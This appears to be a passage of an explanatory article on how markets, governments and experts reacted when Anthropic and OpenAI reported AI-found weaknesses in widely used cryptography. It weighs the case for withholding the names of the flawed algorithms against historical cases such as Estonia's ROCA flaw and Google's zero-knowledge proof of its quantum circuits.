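Bitcoin rose during the days of rumour and fell only about 3% between Tuesday's peak and Prince's posts on Wednesday night, although the official warnings came out in between. It then fell by up to 14% overnight. Traders seem to have reacted more strongly to a blunt executive than to a careful agency, as Zcash's traders did in June when a frank notice followed a reassuring one. But other factors may also have contributed. Four bitcoin wallets untouched since about 2010 each moved 50 coins that night to addresses that hide their public keys. Lenders and exchanges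 closed more than $2 billion of bets made with borrowed money, and investors were also worried about interest rates.

Prince had said overnight that he owned no cryptocurrency, but Cloudflare's shares rose 15% on Thursday, according to Landymore (2026), in *The CEO of Cloudflare Is “Vagueposting About the End of the Internet”*. Cloudflare sells the kind of protection that the agencies were recommending, so its chief executive's alarm was also good publicity. He may still have been sincere, because Cloudflare brought its own deadline for a full move to post-quantum cryptography forward from 2029 to 2027, which would be an expensive step to take only for publicity.

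The second fall is harder to explain. Bitcoin dropped from about $52,000 to $41,445 in the 24 hours to Saturday afternoon, London time, and the market again lost more than $200 billion. EconoTimes attributed this to renewed concern about the security of blockchains, but officials had published no worse news since Wednesday. The fall therefore looks more like forced selling, or selling by holders who expected others to sell, than a reassessment of bitcoin's value. But Britain had confirmed on Thursday that the discovery was valid, and some holders may have taken a day or two to decide that the warnings were serious.

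Sabin judged that much of the damage had been done by the time Anthropic and OpenAI published their statement. Sabin also reported that bitcoin had fallen more than 40% since 4 September. If that measures the fall to Saturday's price of about $41,400, bitcoin was worth about $69,000 in early September. It lost nearly $10,000 before the first warning and about $18,000 afterwards. Roughly a third of the decline therefore came before the warnings, and blaming them for all of it overstates their effect by about half. Bitcoin had been falling since October 2025, when it reached a record above $126,000.

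### What the public learned

By 6 December the position was as follows.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Do the weaknesses exist? | Yes, and Britain confirmed that the discovery is valid |
| Where are they? | In the mathematics of "some" cryptography now in use; nobody named an algorithm |
| Who found them? | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately, with unreleased models |
| When? | "In recent months"; the companies withheld the exact dates |
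| By what method? | Withheld |
| Would an attacker need a quantum computer? | Britain declined to say |
| Are the post-quantum standards affected? | No |
| What should operators do? | List the cryptography they use, assess the risk and move to the new standards |
| Has anyone already used the weaknesses? | Neither the companies nor the agencies addressed this when describing the discoveries |

The companies wrote that the weaknesses "have always existed", presumably meaning that nobody had broken anything recently and that the fault was in the mathematics. But this also means that anyone clever enough could have found them in any year since people began using the algorithms. The NSA came closest to discussing past use when it warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. That warning was about stealing encrypted data, which requires no weakness, rather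 than about exploiting these ones.

The agencies could have included a sentence about past exploitation with little risk. Even admitting that exploitation would leave no trace would not have shown attackers where to look, as long as the statement was about broken encryption in general.

Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, asked in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) whether the NSA, which claims to be America's largest employer of mathematicians, had known of the weaknesses all along. He had no evidence that it did, and wrote that only people with access to classified information could say. If it did, he argued, an earlier warning would have given everyone time for a cheaper and safer change. The US government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose flaws it finds, but Soghoian thinks the procedure favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics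 of cryptography.

The advice suited some readers much better than others. Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, and that people who install automatic updates would get the rest without doing anything. A bank could start on an inventory. Bitcoin holders could only sell their coins or move them to a fresh address, as the owners of the four old wallets had done, because they could not change bitcoin's signature scheme.

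### The argument for not naming the algorithms

The companies did not fully explain why they withheld the names. They wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. The case for withholding the names rests on the assumptions that a name would help attackers, that defenders can manage without it, that dangerous attackers do not already know of the weakness, and that it will stay secret until defenders have moved to other encryption.

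Naming the flawed algorithm helps attackers by telling them where to concentrate. Suppose there are five plausible candidates and an attacker with a strong AI model needs 30 days to search each one. Searching in random order would take 90 days on average, so knowing the name would save 60 days. But an attacker with five times the computing power could search all five at once and finish in 30 days either way, so withholding the name slows well-funded attackers least. Announcing that a weakness existed may also have helped attackers more than naming the algorithm would have, since few people spend 30 days on a problem they believe has no answer.

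Naming the weak algorithm would help defenders decide which systems to convert first, even though the advice to move to post-quantum cryptography is the same whichever algorithm is weak and quantum computers would eventually force the same change. Suppose a bank has 1,000 systems, can convert 50 a month, and has 200 that use the weak algorithm. If it knows which 200, it converts them in the first four months, and they wait two months on average. If it doesn't know, it converts all 1,000 in no particular order over 20 months, and the vulnerable ones wait ten months on average. The bank spends the same money either way, but its vulnerable systems are exposed five times as long on average when it doesn't know which they are.

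Soghoian's objection is about haste as well as order. He fears something like the worldwide repair of computer dates before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. Operators who do not know which repairs are urgent may rush them all and break systems.

The NSA's guidance gave its own operators some help with priorities by listing several methods, not approved for classified networks, that they should find and remove. It did not say that anyone had weakened them. Outsiders immediately read the list as a clue, and within two days several well-known experts had published guesses, one citing an unnamed source. Advice precise enough to show defenders what to replace first also shows attackers what to study first. NIST will face the same problem with its new timetable. If every old standard gets the same retirement date, defenders won't know which to replace first, but if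 one gets an earlier date, everybody will notice.

Attackers who already know the weaknesses gain nothing from having them named, so against them secrecy only keeps defenders uninformed. Two companies found the weaknesses separately within months, which is evidence that others can, and the companies themselves pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones. Whitehouse expected that use of the discovery would remain a matter of national security, limited to states rather than criminals. If so, secrecy mainly needs to hinder a few governments, which have the most mathematicians and computers of any attackers and the least reason to publish what they find. However, naming the weaknesses would most help a government that has not yet found them.

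The secret must also last until systems have moved. Anthropic and OpenAI intend to finish moving their own in the first half of 2027, while Britain's timetable gives its highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. Given the risks of rediscovery and leaks, secrecy can't plausibly protect every slow organisation for four years. It may protect the largest websites, cloud providers and banks for several months, and moving those would considerably reduce what an attacker could gain.

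Another objection to silence is that rumour fills the gap. Zack Korman, who runs a company that makes security software for AI agents, told Sabin to imagine a natural disaster in which the government said one thing and someone who worked with the government said another. The officials had a coordinated text but no rule, or none that was followed, about what the people they briefed could post that evening. A holder who doesn't know which coins are at risk also has a reason to sell all of them. But naming the weak algorithm might have caused a worse fall in any coin that relied on it, and that selling would have been prudent rather than panicked. Nobody can work out from the price whether silence cost holders more than it saved them.

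On balance, the case for withholding the method is strong. The case for withholding the algorithms' names is good for a delay of months but weak for one of years. The companies could have made the delay easier to accept by promising a date for releasing the names. They could also have published a hash of the full account so that others could check it later, as a Bitcoin developer did with a test in 2018.

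### Goldwasser's case for research

Others concluded from the week that nobody should use AI to look for such weaknesses at all. Torpey reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solution could break cryptography. Both companies said they were strengthening the safeguards that keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

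Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued in Fortune on 4 December that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried publicly to break it and failed. If honest researchers stop trying, the system will look as strong as before, but there will be no new evidence of its strength, and hostile researchers will carry on. A ban would also prevent warnings, because if Anthropic and OpenAI had not tested their models, the first person to find the weaknesses might have had no reason to tell anyone.

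The companies cited Goldwasser to defend their testing, and the argument supports that well, but it doesn't settle what they should publish. Studying a weakness for months under an embargo is still research, but outsiders can't check the result. Cryptographers examined Anthropic's lattice paper and within days judged it interesting but harmless. They could not examine the hidden findings, and according to Soghoian those who knew the details had promised to keep them secret, so the public had to take the word of two companies and two governments.

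### Estonia's warning in 2017

Estonia faced a similar choice, with less at stake worldwide but more at home. Early in 2017 researchers, most of them at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, found a flaw, later called ROCA, in software that the German chip maker Infineon supplied for smart cards. The software generated secret keys that were far too easy to work out from the cards' public keys. The researchers estimated that the computing power needed to do this would cost $20,000 to $40,000 for a key of the common size. They told Infineon in February and agreed not to publish until October.

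The flaw affected about 750,000 identity cards in Estonia, a country of 1.3 million people who use the cards to sign contracts, access their bank accounts and vote. The researchers told Estonia's authorities on 30 August. On 5 September, with six weeks of the embargo left, the government warned the public. It said it knew of no attack, identified the affected cards by their date of issue, and closed the public directory of keys that an attacker would have needed. It did not explain the flaw. Online voting went ahead in October's local elections because attacking enough cards to change a result would have been very expensive.

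The researchers published an outline on 16 October, with a tool for testing keys, and held back the full method until a conference about two weeks later. The delay gave little protection against experts, since the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange reconstructed an attack from the outline. Estonia suspended the old certificates on its cards at the start of November. Cardholders could renew them from home, although the update service had trouble keeping up with demand.

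Estonia's example supports naming the affected product early while withholding the method. Cardholders could tell whether they were at risk, and they would soon have a specific step to take. But Estonia's government issued the cards, could switch them off and had a replacement method ready within weeks. Nobody has that control over a mathematical weakness that many countries' systems share. Bernstein and Lange's work also supports those who fear hints, since a partial description was enough for skilled readers to work out the method. The public information in September was a list of cards and a date of issue, which gave such readers much less to work with.

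### Google's proof without publication

In March 2026 Google tried a method that lets outsiders check a dangerous result without seeing it. Its researchers, working with outside cryptographers, had estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the machine's basic components, could break the signatures that protect most cryptocurrencies in minutes. No such machine existed, but earlier estimates had required about 20 times as many qubits. The reduction came from better circuits, the step-by-step instructions for the machine, which Google kept secret. It published the estimates with a zero-knowledge proof that circuits of that size existed and worked.

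Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s. Suppose a locksmith says she can open any lock of a certain make, but won't reveal how. A sceptic takes 20 boxes, puts a coin in each with heads or tails showing, locks them and hands them over. The locksmith opens them behind a curtain, then comes back and says which side of each coin was showing. Someone guessing would get all 20 right about once in a million attempts. The sceptic is therefore convinced that she can open the locks, but has learned nothing about how she does it.

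Google's version replaced the sceptic with a public computer program. The company first published a hash of its secret circuits, so that it could not swap them later. The program confirmed that the circuits matched the hash, then used the hash to pick test questions, so that Google could not choose easy ones. The program ran the circuits on an ordinary computer, checked the answers and counted the operations. Cryptographic software then produced a short file proving that the program had run on circuits with that hash and that the circuits had passed. Anyone could check the file without seeing the circuits.

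Random tests leave a small doubt, which more tests reduce. A circuit that gave wrong answers to 1% of questions would pass 1,000 random tests only about once in 23,000 attempts, and Google used thousands of tests.

The checking program can itself contain errors. In April the security company Trail of Bits found several in Google's program and used them to produce an accepted proof that it had better circuits than Google's, though it had none. Google corrected the program, and the company's estimates still held. Zcash's Orchard pool had the same kind of problem.

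A proof of this kind could have shown in December whether the weaknesses were real. Outsiders would not have had to rely on Whitehouse's assurance that the discovery was valid, and experts could have stopped arguing about whether the agencies were merely repeating old advice. It might also have limited the rumours about severity by giving a figure for the resources an attack would need.

But someone who proves a statement has to publish it, and "We can break this algorithm in so many steps" names the algorithm. The companies could in principle have proved something vaguer, for instance that at least one standard on a list of ten was weaker than people believed. That would have kept the name secret, but banks would have had the same trouble setting priorities, and holders of every coin would have had the same worry. Also, a program can't test every discovery, and only people who know the findings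 can say whether it could test these.

A proof would also have confirmed only the alarming part of the message. It can show that an attack needs at most a certain amount of computing resources. "No immediate threat" depends on the attack needing at least a certain amount, and on nobody having a more efficient one, which cryptographers don't know how to prove for the systems in wide use. Anyone who doubted the agencies on that point would still have doubted them. Google could prove that it had its circuits, but it had no way to prove that nobody else had found them first or already used the weaknesses.
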